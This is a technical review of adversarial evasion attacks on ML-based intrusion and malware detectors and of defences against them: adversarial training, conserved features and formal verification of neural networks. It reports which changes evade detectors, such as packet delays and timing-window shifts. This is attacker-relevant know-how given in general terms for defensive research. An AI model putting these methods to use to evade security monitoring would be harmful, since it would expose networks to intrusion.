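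### Asking a verifier about the attacker's own changes

An alternative is to restrict the feature-space search from the start, so that every vector it returns should be realisable. Flood and colleagues tried this on SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request, in this case to copy the database's contents. Their detector, a small neural network with ordinary training, reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms.

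The choice of features makes the restriction plausible. The features record the size, flags and timing of individual packets, so padding a packet changes only one size and delaying it changes only one time gap. This nearly meets the condition under which a feature-space attack implies a real one.

Flood and colleagues parsed the first 26 packets of each flow. The attacker sends about 12 of them and can influence three features of each, so roughly 36 features are controllable. They started with a specification that fixed every feature at its recorded value and required the label "malicious". They then picked up to 16 of the controllable features at random, allowed each to rise by up to a set limit, and used the verifier to search for a counterexample in the enlarged region. They repeated this 50 times with different random selections and raised the limit in steps of 0.1, with each feature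 scaled from 0 to 1. The process took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop.

Counterexamples began to appear once features could rise by more than 0.2, a fifth of their full range. Flood and colleagues then allowed only one type of change at a time:

- Delaying packets was by far the most effective. A few long delays worked, and so did a larger number of short ones.
- Padding packets produced counterexamples only with much wider limits.
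- Switching on extra TCP flags, the markers in a packet's header that manage the connection, produced none.

Since the verifier covers its whole region, no evasive combination of flags existed for the flows and feature selections tested. When only three delays of up to 0.5 were allowed, the verifier found no evasive inputs, but it did find some when other features could change too. The results also depended on the original flow, since some flows could evade the model only through delays, while others could also evade it through other changes.

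These results describe one trained model, as Flood and colleagues point out. Another detector might depend more on packet size, and padding would then work best.

They also never sent the counterexamples. They "consider" a counterexample realisable if it follows their rule, which lets attackers change only their own packets and only by increasing a feature. The rule excludes obvious impossibilities, such as negative gaps between packets or changes to the server's replies. Following it doesn't guarantee that the web application will accept a padded request or that the connection will survive a long delay. Padding can also make a packet too large for the network to carry whole, so it arrives as two packets and shifts every later packet's position among the 26.

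The same rule excludes inserting packets, which would shift all later packets and lower some feature values. The experiment could therefore have found attacks that fail in practice and missed others that would succeed.

### Rebuilding packets from counterexamples

Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), goes further by writing packets to a file. Vehicle, a language for writing specifications and passing them to a verifier, supplies a counterexample, and PackGen, a traffic generator that Flood wrote, turns it into a PCAP file.

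PackGen reads recorded traffic and summarises it as a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Each state is a type of packet, defined by its direction, approximate size, approximate time gap, flags and a few other properties. A conversion program edits the chain to match the counterexample. PackGen then generates a flow by walking through the edited chain at random and filling in exact sizes and times from stored statistics. The rebuilt flow is a new one drawn from an edited summary, so it matters how faithful the summary is.

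Flood compared about 4,000 recorded flows from a denial-of-service attack on a web server with about 4,000 generated ones. Recorded flows had on average 5.99 packets from the attacker and a volume of 1,357 bytes, while generated flows had 6.01 packets and 1,409 bytes. The volume varied more in the generated flows, with a standard deviation of 3,686 bytes against 3,153. A statistical test found no significant difference in any of eight features, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.97. Flood calls the two packet-count distributions "certainly identical" based on the p-value of 0.97, which is too strong, since a high p-value means only that the test detected no difference. The test also compared each feature separately, so it could not show whether the features occur in the right combinations.

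Timing was harder to reproduce. Flood tried four formulas for generating the gaps between packets, and the best, a gamma distribution, still left flow durations off by about 0.3 seconds. The thesis attributes this error to PackGen's sorting of the gaps into wide bands, which keeps the chain small. Flood's attackers could delay a packet by about one second, so the error is not negligible compared with the changes the generator has to reproduce.

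The attack itself used the first ten packets of each flow and two small networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The attacker could change the sizes of their own packets by about 20%, delay them, or do both. Flood compared Vehicle with a version of PGD adapted to the same limits. The table of results calls its figures adversarial accuracy, but they make sense only as the share of successful attacks, because Flood treats a higher figure as a better result for the attacker:

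| Permitted changes | Ordinary network, PGD and Vehicle | Adversarially trained network, PGD | Adversarially trained network, Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 100% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Times | 100% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Sizes and times | 100% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

Vehicle found more attacks than PGD in one of the six comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points. Flood attributes the difference to PGD's search method, which follows the gradient towards a point that may lie outside the permitted limits and can pass over other evasive vectors on the way. The explanation is sound, but the thesis's claim that Vehicle outperforms PGD rests on a small margin. Flood adds that Vehicle is considerably slower and does not scale to very large networks.

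Flood marks all six combinations of network and attacker as "replayable", defined as the successful creation of evasive PackGen flows, and reports that the files contain flows with the same characteristics as the counterexamples. The thesis doesn't give the rate at which these flows evaded the detector after their features were extracted again, so the mark could mean that one flow evaded it or that all of them did. The rate matters because PackGen draws sizes and times at random, and the detector could easily catch a flow rebuilt from a counterexample that lies just past the decision boundary.

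Flood also did not replay the files against a server. PackGen writes the packets of both sides, so the server's replies in a file come from the chain. PackGen can keep the original packet contents or replace them with random data. A flood may still work with random contents, but an SQL injection would lose the commands that make it an attack.

### When saving the file undoes the attack

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) measured what happens when adversarial feature vectors are converted into traffic files. They used PANDA, an attack that Swain and colleagues presented in 2024. PANDA converts 235 packets into a black-and-white image of 235 by 235 pixels. Each row is a packet, and each pixel is one bit of its addresses, ports, length or timing. Because the image can be converted back into packets,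 PANDA seems to remove the gap between feature space and problem space. The attack changes only the 32 columns that encode the time since the previous packet, using a one-step method related to PGD.

The altered images clearly shifted the reconstruction error of the autoencoder used as the detector while they were held in memory. But when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as PCAP files, parsed the files and measured the error again, it had returned almost to its value for the unaltered malicious traffic. They show this in a chart but do not quantify how much of the shift was lost. They attribute it to saved files storing times in whole microseconds and requiring timestamps to move forwards, which partly undoes the attack's carefully chosen values.

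Another likely cause is that the attack's formula produces values that aren't valid bits. Bunzel and Siwakoti set ε to 0.5 in all their experiments, so a 0 that the attack raises and a 1 that it lowers both become 0.5. Images made from packets can be converted back into packets, but an image containing values of 0.5 must be rounded first, because each bit of a timestamp must be 0 or 1.

Bunzel and Siwakoti tested one defence on the images in memory, using 39,058 altered windows of traffic and as many unaltered ones. It caught 99.7% of the altered windows with two false alarms, but those windows lose most of their effect when the traffic is saved. Saving removed most of the benefit to the attacker but left enough irregular timing for a specialised detector to identify altered traffic. On the re-parsed files, that detector caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered windows, or 98.6%, with one false alarm.

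Bunzel and Siwakoti call PANDA-style attacks feasible against realistic traffic, but they also say that the loss limits the practical threat of the current version. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the measurements support the second. The measurements do not show that timing attacks fail in general, and Bunzel and Siwakoti expect that later versions could survive being saved.

### Which changes survive

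The experiments cover the steps from vector to working attack unevenly:

| Experiment | Evasion measured on rebuilt packets | Sent to a running target | Harm checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target vector, then nearest traffic | Yes | Yes, by replay | In two of six recordings |
| SQL injection counterexamples | No packets rebuilt | No | No |
| PackGen with Vehicle | Marked as evasive, without a rate | No | No |
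| PANDA, saved and parsed again | Yes, with most of the effect lost | No | No |

The gap between feature-space and real success rates varies too much for a single correction to work. PANDA's attacks lost nearly all their effectiveness at the first step, when the traffic was turned into a file. Han and colleagues kept success rates above 97% for half of their recordings because they searched among actual packets.

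The attacker could change packet timing in all four experiments, and this was by far the most effective change in the SQL injection experiment. Changing timing is attractive because a sender can delay a packet without altering its contents, so the attack is less likely to break. But timing is the property an attacker controls least precisely, because files store rounded timestamps and the network adds delays before the packets reach the detector. Rounding and network delays will defeat an attack that depends on individual microseconds, but not one that relies on a one-second delay.

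In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) designed a timing attack that needs less precision. Many industrial detectors divide traffic into fixed windows and compute statistics for each one. If a window ends at 1.00 seconds and a packet would arrive at 0.98, a delay of 0.03 seconds moves it into the next window and changes the statistics of both. The attacker keeps these shifts within the flow's normal variation and never queries the detector. Rounding to microseconds would hardly disturb the shifts, but network delays that vary by a few hundredths of a second might.

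Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack on two industrial datasets against three types of model. It lowered detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute and left detection almost unchanged for other categories. A competing attack that queried the detector many times per window succeeded more often. The basic version of the attack Ennaji and colleagues tested can also send packets earlier than planned, which only the originator of the traffic can do. They therefore separately tested a version for an attacker who relays packets and can only delay them.

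## Does training on feature-space attacks protect against realisable ones?

Adversarial training needs many attack examples, and feature-space attacks can generate them quickly. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed two attacks on Windows malware detectors. PGD, a feature-space attack, took 0.002 seconds per example. An attack that edits the program file and checks in a sandbox that the program still works took 45 seconds. At those speeds, generating 1,500 training examples would take three seconds with PGD and nearly 19 hours with the other attack.

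Defenders would therefore like to train on impossible feature vectors and still be protected against real attacks. This could work if learning to resist a wide range of changes also makes a model resist real attacks, but it could fail if those attacks change the features in ways the training didn't cover.

Researchers have tested this by retraining one copy of a detector on a feature-space attack and another on a problem-space attack. They then run the problem-space attack against both and count how many malicious samples each still detects. The second copy has already trained on the attack used in the test, so its score is better treated as a rough upper limit for the first copy than as a fair comparison. The studies date from 2017 to 2023 and mostly used support vector machines (SVMs), random forests and small neural networks, so their exact figures may not apply to newer detectors.

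### PDF malware

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compares four PDF malware detectors. Two of them use features based on a file's structure. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and the detector SL2013 has a yes/no feature for each of 6,087 common paths through that tree. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when the file is opened. SL2013's successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings and has 961 features.

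The other two detectors, PDFRate-R and PDFRate-B, use 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size, its author and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses their numeric values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each one is zero. All four detectors use the same kind of SVM, so differences between them come mainly from the features.

The feature-space attack starts from a malicious vector x_M and looks for a vector x that minimises

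f(x) + λ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,i)²

Here f is the malicious score, and the second term penalises changes to the original vector. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps. Tong and colleagues labelled the resulting vectors "malicious", added them to the training data, retrained the detector, and repeated the process.

For the comparison, they retrained other copies on EvadeML, the attack by Xu and colleagues that searches by mutating actual PDF files. They then ran EvadeML from 100 malicious files held out of training. The table gives the share of these files that EvadeML failed to disguise:

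| Detector | No adversarial training | Trained on feature-space attack | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Feature-space training made the structural detectors much harder to evade, but about a third of the files still evaded them. For PDFRate-R, it worked slightly better than training on the real attack. However, all 100 test files are malicious, so a detector can improve its score by calling more files malicious. PDFRate-R did lose accuracy on ordinary files, especially at thresholds that allow few false alarms.

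PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML without adversarial training, which surprised Tong and colleagues. It uses the same 135 measurements as PDFRate-R, which caught only 2% of the files, but converts them to yes/no features. One plausible reason for the difference is that a mutation can easily change a keyword count, but changing a yes/no feature from 1 to 0 requires removing every instance of the object, which may break the malware.

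### Conserved features

The feature-space attack on SL2013 can switch off any feature, including those the malware needs. If it removes /OpenAction/JS, for instance, the new vector may correspond to a file whose malicious script never runs. Training on that vector would then train the detector to classify a harmless file as malicious.

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would break the malicious function. To find these features, they delete one object at a time from a malicious PDF and run the file in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour persists, the corresponding feature is not conserved. They then replace each remaining object with one from a benign file and run the test again. The features needed can differ between files, so they drop a feature if the files that don't need it outnumber those that do by at least three to one. They also drop any feature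 that depends on a dropped one.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Several concern JavaScript, but the list also includes /Pages, which appears in benign files too. A standard statistical method that reduced SL2013 to its eight most useful features kept only three of the conserved ones, because it selects features that distinguish malicious from benign files, without information about which ones the malware needs to run.

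When Tong and colleagues repeated the feature-space training with the conserved features fixed, SL2013's detection rate against EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. SL2013 also did better on ordinary files than after unconstrained training. Fixing eight of 6,087 features still lets the others take impossible combinations, so a few well-chosen constraints can improve training even if most of the examples remain unrealisable.

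However, it is hard to predict which constraints will work. Fixing only the features that involve JavaScript gave SL2013 a detection rate of 100%, better than with all eight fixed, but it gave Hidost a rate of 53%, worse than with no constraint. Tong and colleagues also defined conserved features only for yes/no features, so the method does not carry over directly to packet sizes and times.

### What the 96% gap in Android malware measures

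Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, applied the same design to Android, using about 75,000 benign and 5,700 malicious apps. They report that the gap between the two kinds of training "may increase to 96%". This figure comes from one attack on one detector, MaMaDroid, whose features are the probabilities that a call from one group of code in an app goes to another group.

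The attack moves pieces of code elsewhere in the app and updates the references to them, so the app still works but its calls follow a different pattern. The original MaMaDroid detected none of 100 apps altered in this way. It detected 96 after training on the attack, but still none after training on either of two feature-space attacks. The 96% is therefore the difference in percentage points between two detection rates, in the most extreme of ten main comparisons.

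The feature-space attacks in this comparison were also crude. One was the search used by Tong and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues adapted to MaMaDroid by adding 0.01 to feature values. The other, salt and pepper, sets randomly chosen features to their minimum or maximum until the label changes. Neither attack imitates the way moving code shifts probability from some features to others. The experiment shows only that these two attacks do not mimic the real one, though Berger and colleagues conclude that feature-space attacks cannot. An attack that moved probability between features might have done better.

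The gaps were much smaller for DREBIN. The table shows how many of 100 altered apps it detected:

| Change to the app | No adversarial training | Trained on the feature-by-feature search | Trained on salt and pepper | Trained on the same change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide suspicious calls and strings in the code | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Encrypt strings in the code | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Disguise all permission requests | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
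| Disguise a random subset of permission requests | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |

The better of the two feature-space methods fell 7 to 10 apps short of training on the change itself when attackers changed the code, and 25 to 33 apps short when they disguised permissions. Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to the large weights DREBIN gives to permissions, whereas a code change such as encrypting a string may not alter any feature.

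Feature-space training can also reduce detection. When Berger and colleagues replaced DREBIN's linear model with a neural network, training on the feature-by-feature search lowered its detection of apps with disguised permissions from 61 to 50 out of 100. A fall of this size is probably real. Smaller differences mean little, because each result rests on only 100 apps and the starting values for the same attack differ by up to three apps across the paper.

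### Text, botnets and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues made the comparison in three fields, with a different result in each. For text, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. The unrealistic attack introduced spelling errors, and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. Under the synonym attack, the ordinary model classified 5.5% of film reviews correctly. Training on misspellings raised this to 9.3%, and training on synonyms raised it to 17.7%. For offensive tweets, the figures were 11.6%, 19.2% and 43.2%. Training on misspellings remained less effective than training on synonyms even with up to four times as many misspelled examples.

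For botnet traffic (the communications of hijacked computers under common control), cheap training seemed to solve the problem entirely. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one feature and then updates the related ones, so that, for example, total bytes still equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. All of its vectors satisfied the constraints that Dyrmishi and colleagues checked, and none of PGD's did. Yet training on PGD was just as effective against FENCE as training on FENCE itself:

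| Botnet | Detected under FENCE, no adversarial training | Trained on PGD | Trained on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 71% | 100% | 100% |

These perfect scores are limited evidence of protection against realisable attacks. FENCE is itself a feature-space attack, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept its design as a guarantee that real traffic could produce the vectors, without building that traffic. The scores also count only botnet samples, so a model that labelled everything as botnet traffic would get 100%.

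The paper measures performance on unaltered data by how well each model ranks botnet samples above benign ones, which does not show how many false alarms the model raises at the threshold in use. For Rbot, even before the attack, the model scored a random botnet sample above a random benign one only 63.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result also does not hold for all traffic detectors, since more than four in five attacks still evaded Flood's adversarially trained network.

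For Windows malware, training on feature-space attacks barely improved detection of realistic ones. The detector was a random forest, and the realistic attack was AIMED, a slow attack that edits program files. Without adversarial training, the forest detected 76.3% of the altered programs. Training on PGD raised this to 76.8%, while training on AIMED raised it to 95.2%. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

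A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues generated the PGD examples against a separate neural network, which may have different weaknesses. This doesn't seem to explain PGD's failure, because training on examples from MoEvA2, a genetic search that needs no gradient, did no better, leaving detection at 75.8%. All of MoEvA2's vectors satisfied the known constraints on Windows program features, yet they gave no protection against Windows malware. Against FENCE, vectors that satisfied none of the known constraints gave full protection. Whether training examples pass a validity check is therefore evidently a poor predictor of whether training on them will help.

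### An argument for ignoring side effects

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) give a reason in *PAD* why training on impossible feature vectors might do no harm. Let R be the set of feature vectors that real attacks can produce, and let B be a larger set that contains R but ignores the dependencies between features. If a model resists the vector in B with the highest loss, it resists every real attack. This argument applies the reasoning of Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem to training.

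The argument is valid, but its three conditions are hard to meet. B must contain R, the search must find the worst vector in B or come close to it, and the model must classify that vector correctly.

A small perturbation ball usually fails the first condition. Li and colleagues instead limited each feature to changes an attacker can make to an app, such as injecting or hiding an API call, and put no limit on how many features can change. They also left out some features that are easy to rename or inject, such as package names.

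The second condition is difficult because finding the best combination of yes/no changes is computationally intractable in general. PAD therefore adds a second network that measures how unusual a vector is, and the attacker has to evade both. The second network is convex (bowl-shaped), so if it has enough weight relative to the curvature of the malware detector's loss, the attacker's objective has a single peak, which a gradient search can approach. In practice, Li and colleagues still measured some upward curvature on one of the two datasets, so a single peak was not guaranteed there.

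The third condition probably explains why the same idea worked poorly for SL2013. The unconstrained search by Tong and colleagues allowed every combination of yes/no features, including the vectors of benign files. A detector that labels those vectors malicious will also misclassify the benign files. Only the penalty λ kept the search away from them, and lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.005 made SL2013 slightly more robust but clearly worse on ordinary files.

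Conserved features would then help by removing many of the vectors that describe harmless files. A constraint can be useful in training even if it leaves some unrealisable vectors, as long as it keeps the classifier from learning to label harmless files as malicious.

PAD's robustness came with more false alarms. The share of benign apps that it flagged rose from 0.45% to 2.36% on a dataset based on DREBIN's malware collection, and from 2.73% to 8.58% on the Malscan dataset. PAD kept its accuracy above 81% under 30 attacks on the first dataset and above 83% under 27 attacks on Malscan. The exceptions were mimicry attacks, which make malware resemble benign apps. One that chose the best of 30 benign apps to imitate reduced accuracy on Malscan to 65%.

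Most of those attacks were searches in feature space, but Li and colleagues also tested modified apps. They report that PAD did better against these apps than Symantec's and Comodo's scanners, about as well as Microsoft's, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The comparison was somewhat unfair to PAD, because the attacker knew its features but not those of the commercial scanners.

Li and colleagues also mention preliminary experiments in which side-effect features did not notably weaken the attacks. This agrees with Zaro's finding that repairing broken identities in traffic features hardly changed detection rates. However, Li and colleagues' result applies to a feature set from which they had already removed several kinds of features, and it gives little reason to expect the same for MaMaDroid, where moving code once changes many probabilities together.

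### Training on real attacks can be too narrow

A defender with enough resources may prefer to train the detector on working problem-space attacks. This gave the best result in nearly all the comparisons above, but most of them tested the detector against the same attack used in training. When Tong and colleagues tested detectors against a different attack, feature-space training often did better.

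MalGAN uses a neural network to choose benign features to add to malware. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of its examples, while those trained in feature space with conserved features caught all of them. Tong and colleagues count the attack as realisable because it only adds features, and an attacker can add the corresponding objects to a file. That assumption is reasonable for structural detectors, but they did not turn MalGAN's output into PDF files, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on actual files.

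Another attack, which did use real files, replaced seven keywords, such as /JavaScript, with equivalent hexadecimal codes that the feature extractor failed to recognise. PDFRate-R detected 30% of these files after training on EvadeML and 100% after feature-space training. A version of PDFRate-B that used only the four conserved features detected none, because the codes hid those features. The full PDFRate-B, which also used other features, detected 98% after feature-space training with the same four features fixed.

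Feature-space training helped more against some attacks than others. In reverse mimicry, the attacker inserts a malicious script into a benign PDF, sometimes at a path that is not among the structural detectors' features. Detectors trained on EvadeML mostly failed against this attack, and feature-space training with conserved features helped only partly. If the feature map does not record where the script is, training can use only any other traces the insertion leaves.

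Part of the advantage of feature-space training may come from the variety of its examples. Tong and colleagues used only 40 malicious files to generate examples with EvadeML, because each file took so long. The general procedure they describe attacks all 5,586 malicious files in the training set. A detector trained on real attacks from thousands of files might also have generalised better.

Berger and colleagues found that training a detector on one real attack can protect it against another, mainly when both alter the same part of the app. Training DREBIN on apps with all permissions disguised raised its detection rate by 42 percentage points on apps with a random subset disguised, about as much as training on that second attack did. Training on encrypted strings did not improve detection of the random-subset attack. Training the neural network on either attack on the code lowered its detection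 rate by 7 points on apps with all permissions disguised. The text experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues fit this pattern. Training on one synonym attack raised accuracy against another from 12.2% to 27.5% on film reviews.

### What predicts whether protection transfers

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the attacks move an example. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare sizes, they divided the distance an attack moves an example by the distance from the original example to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker is aiming for. In the following table, the last column divides the improvement from unrealistic training by the improvement from realistic training, both measured under the realistic attack:

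| Task | Similarity of direction | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack | Share of the improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

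Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that training on unrealistic examples helps if they move in the same direction as realistic ones, by a similar amount, and change the same features. The contrast between botnets and Windows malware supports this. PGD barely moved the Windows programs, and in a rather different direction from AIMED, so training on its examples hardly changed the classifier in the region that AIMED reaches.

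AIMED's average size may be misleading. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. The two standard deviations have probably been swapped, in which case a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average.

The text results fit this explanation less well. The two text attacks changed examples in closely matching directions and by similar amounts, yet training on unrealistic examples achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. For botnets, FENCE moved some examples four times as far as PGD did, but training on PGD examples still protected completely against FENCE.

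One reason may be that the measurements are not comparable. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured changes in the input features for botnets and malware, but for text they measured changes in the model's latent representation, the numbers in its last hidden layer. The model bases its decision on this layer, so any attack that changes the label has to move the example towards the other class there. Even attacks that exploit different weaknesses should therefore move examples in somewhat similar directions.

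For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues instead point to how widely the examples are spread. In the latent representation, misspelled sentences formed tight clusters, while sentences with synonyms covered more of the area around the decision boundary. The total distance of the altered positive reviews from their centre was 72% greater for synonyms than for misspellings, but for non-offensive tweets the difference was only 6%. A training attack can therefore move examples in the right direction on average and still miss most of the places where the model is vulnerable.

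The overlap between the features that PGD and FENCE changed most probably best explains the botnet result. PGD changed every feature it was allowed to change, most of them slightly, but it changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 far more than the rest. FENCE also changed that feature most. The model apparently had one main weakness, and training on either attack was enough to expose it.

The Windows detector had no such single weakness. AIMED changed 266 features in every example, many related to the system functions a program imports, while MoEvA2 changed only features related to byte frequencies. PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features, including those AIMED changed, but by tiny amounts. Training on examples that change the same features as a real attack is therefore not enough if the real attack changes them much more.

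The feature representation affects all of these properties. It determines whether a mutation changes any feature values, as with PDFRate-B's yes/no features, and whether several features must change together, as with MaMaDroid's probabilities.

None of these studies varied one property while keeping the others fixed, and Dyrmishi and colleagues examined only three fields. The measures are therefore better for diagnosing a failure than for predicting success. They also require some realisable attacks for comparison, and a defender who has those can test the hardened detector directly. This test can be fairly small, since Tong and colleagues and Berger and colleagues found gaps of 25 points or more with 100 altered samples per attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that if training on a small number of unrealistic examples brings no improvement, training on more won't either, although they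 tried only about four times as many.

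## What does a verified guarantee in feature space promise about real attacks?

A detector that resists every attack used in its training may still fail against an attack found by a better search. A verifier can rule out such failures within a chosen region of feature space by proving that the model labels every vector there correctly. The proof applies to a real attack only if that attack's feature vector lies in the region.

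### How a verifier checks a whole region

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If we fix which ReLUs are "on" (passing a positive number along) and which are "off" (giving zero), the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Finding a misclassified vector then means solving a set of linear inequalities, which is a routine problem.

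Take an invented detector with one feature x, the longest gap between two packets divided by 100 seconds. Its malicious score is

s(x) = 1 − max(0, 10x − 2) − max(0, −30x)

and it labels a flow malicious if the score is above zero. Each "max" is a ReLU. A recorded attack has a gap of 2 seconds, so x = 0.02. The specification requires the label "malicious" for every x within ε = 0.1 of that value, which means from −0.08 to 0.12. A verifier could proceed like this:

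1. It bounds the input of each ReLU. In this region, 10x − 2 lies between −2.8 and −0.8, so the ReLU that contains it is always off. The other input, −30x, lies between −3.6 and 2.4, so its ReLU can be on or off.
2. It assumes that this ReLU is off, which requires x ≥ 0. The score is then always 1, so there is no misclassified vector here.
3. It assumes that the ReLU is on, which requires x < 0. The score is then 1 + 30x, which falls below zero when x is less than −1/30. The verifier returns a value in this range, such as x = −0.05, as a counterexample.

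The counterexample has a gap of −5 seconds, which is impossible in real traffic. If the designer adds the condition x ≥ 0 to the specification, only the case in step 2 remains. The verifier then proves that the detector catches the attack at any gap from 0 to 12 seconds.

Flood and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier that combines bounds and case splits with a version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. Their usual network has 384 hidden neurons. If each can be on or off, there are up to 2³⁸⁴ combinations, so the method works only because the bounds eliminate most of them early.

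Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Marabou's entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes its analysis as complete. In practice, Marabou can still run out of time or fail to resolve a non-linear function, as *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) notes. That project always got a conclusive answer, but its networks had a single layer of ten ReLU neurons.

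Flood and colleagues wrote their specifications in Vehicle. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Vehicle uses Marabou by default because Marabou accepts a wider range of specifications than more specialised verifiers.

Other methods give up completeness for speed. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, without splitting the problem into cases. It treats the inputs of each neuron as if they could vary independently, so the limits can be too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, it would put x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. A proof by this method is valid, but the method can fail to prove a guarantee that is true. *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation* (Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues, 2024) uses interval bound propagation to certify the accuracy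 of intrusion detectors for perturbations from 0.0001 to 0.9.

### Which attackers a proof covers

Let R be the region in the specification and A the set of all vectors that an attacker can produce by modifying a given attack while keeping it working. The verifier proves that g(x) is "malicious" for every x in R. This proof protects against the attacker exactly when A lies entirely inside R.

In the delay example, R runs from 0 to 0.12. An attacker who adds 10 seconds to the 2-second gap produces x = 0.12, which the proof covers. Adding 30 seconds produces x = 0.32 and a score of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the detector labels the attack benign. The proof is still correct because it only covers gaps of up to 12 seconds.

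Another detector might also catch the longer delay, but the defender would need evidence beyond the proof to know that. The value of ε alone does not show how long a delay the proof covers, because it depends on how the designer scaled the feature. If x were the gap divided by 300 seconds, ε = 0.1 would cover an added delay of 30 seconds. On the original scale, the smallest and largest perturbations that Nowroozi and colleagues considered would correspond to 0.01 seconds and 90 seconds.

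Impossible vectors inside R cause a different problem, which is that they can prevent a proof, as the gap of −5 seconds did, even if the model labels all real traffic in R correctly. They cannot make a proof false, because a model that labels every vector in R correctly also labels the realisable ones correctly. Removing the impossible vectors from R therefore does not reduce protection against real attacks.

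Containment is much easier to refute than to establish. A single working attack outside R refutes it, but no number of recorded attacks inside R can rule out that the attacker could produce another one outside. To establish containment, the defender needs an argument that covers everything the attacker can do and how the feature extractor responds. For instance, the hexadecimal codes that hid keywords from PDFRate-R's extractor changed a file's vector without changing what the file did.

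### Local and global specifications

Flood and colleagues compare two ways of choosing R. A local specification covers a ball around one recorded flow, while a global specification covers every flow that fits a description, even if the dataset contains no similar flow.

They designed their features to suit such descriptions. Vehicle supports only simple logic and arithmetic, so they avoided statistics that depend heavily on one another, such as mean packet size. They recorded the properties of individual packets, the protocol, and TimeElapsed, which is the time since the previous flow between the same two addresses. An expert sorts the features into three groups. Related features should determine the label, bounded features may vary within certain limits without affecting it, and the effect of unknown features is left for the model to learn.

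Their simplest specification concerns port scans by the tool nmap, which makes short, very regular connections. For every flow x,

if TimeElapsed ≤ β and αᵢ ≤ size of packet i ≤ βᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3, then the label is "malicious".

The researchers chose the limits α and β. The rule does not constrain flags, so the proof has to hold for every combination of flags, including impossible ones. After ordinary training, the network satisfied none of the port-scan specifications, even when Flood and colleagues narrowed the limits. It satisfied them after adversarial training in which PGD searched the specification's region instead of a ball.

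Denial-of-service floods required longer rules. One rule describes how a TCP connection normally opens, with packets of 52, 52 and 40 bytes that have fixed directions and flags. Others describe a normal web request, normal gaps between packets and normal packet sizes. Flood and colleagues combined these rules into four specifications, for malformed connections, infrequent web traffic, rapid web traffic and traffic with unusual gaps.

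Allowing alternatives within a rule can greatly increase the number of checks needed to verify it. If each of ten packets can travel in either direction, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check. Flood and colleagues reduced the number of checks to 16 by keeping only four common sequences of directions, which account for about 60% of the malicious training flows. The proof does not cover flows with other sequences. If an attacker can change the sequence by sending an extra packet, the attack may fall outside R even though its purpose and most of its packets stay the same.

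The specification for password guessing is even narrower. As printed, it applies only to flows whose first ten packets have exactly the sizes of a known login exchange. If an attacker pads one of those packets by a single byte, the specification no longer covers the flow, although the guess may work just as well. The specification is global in that it covers any flow with those sizes, but those flows can be a small fraction of what an attacker can send.

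### Refining a specification by hand

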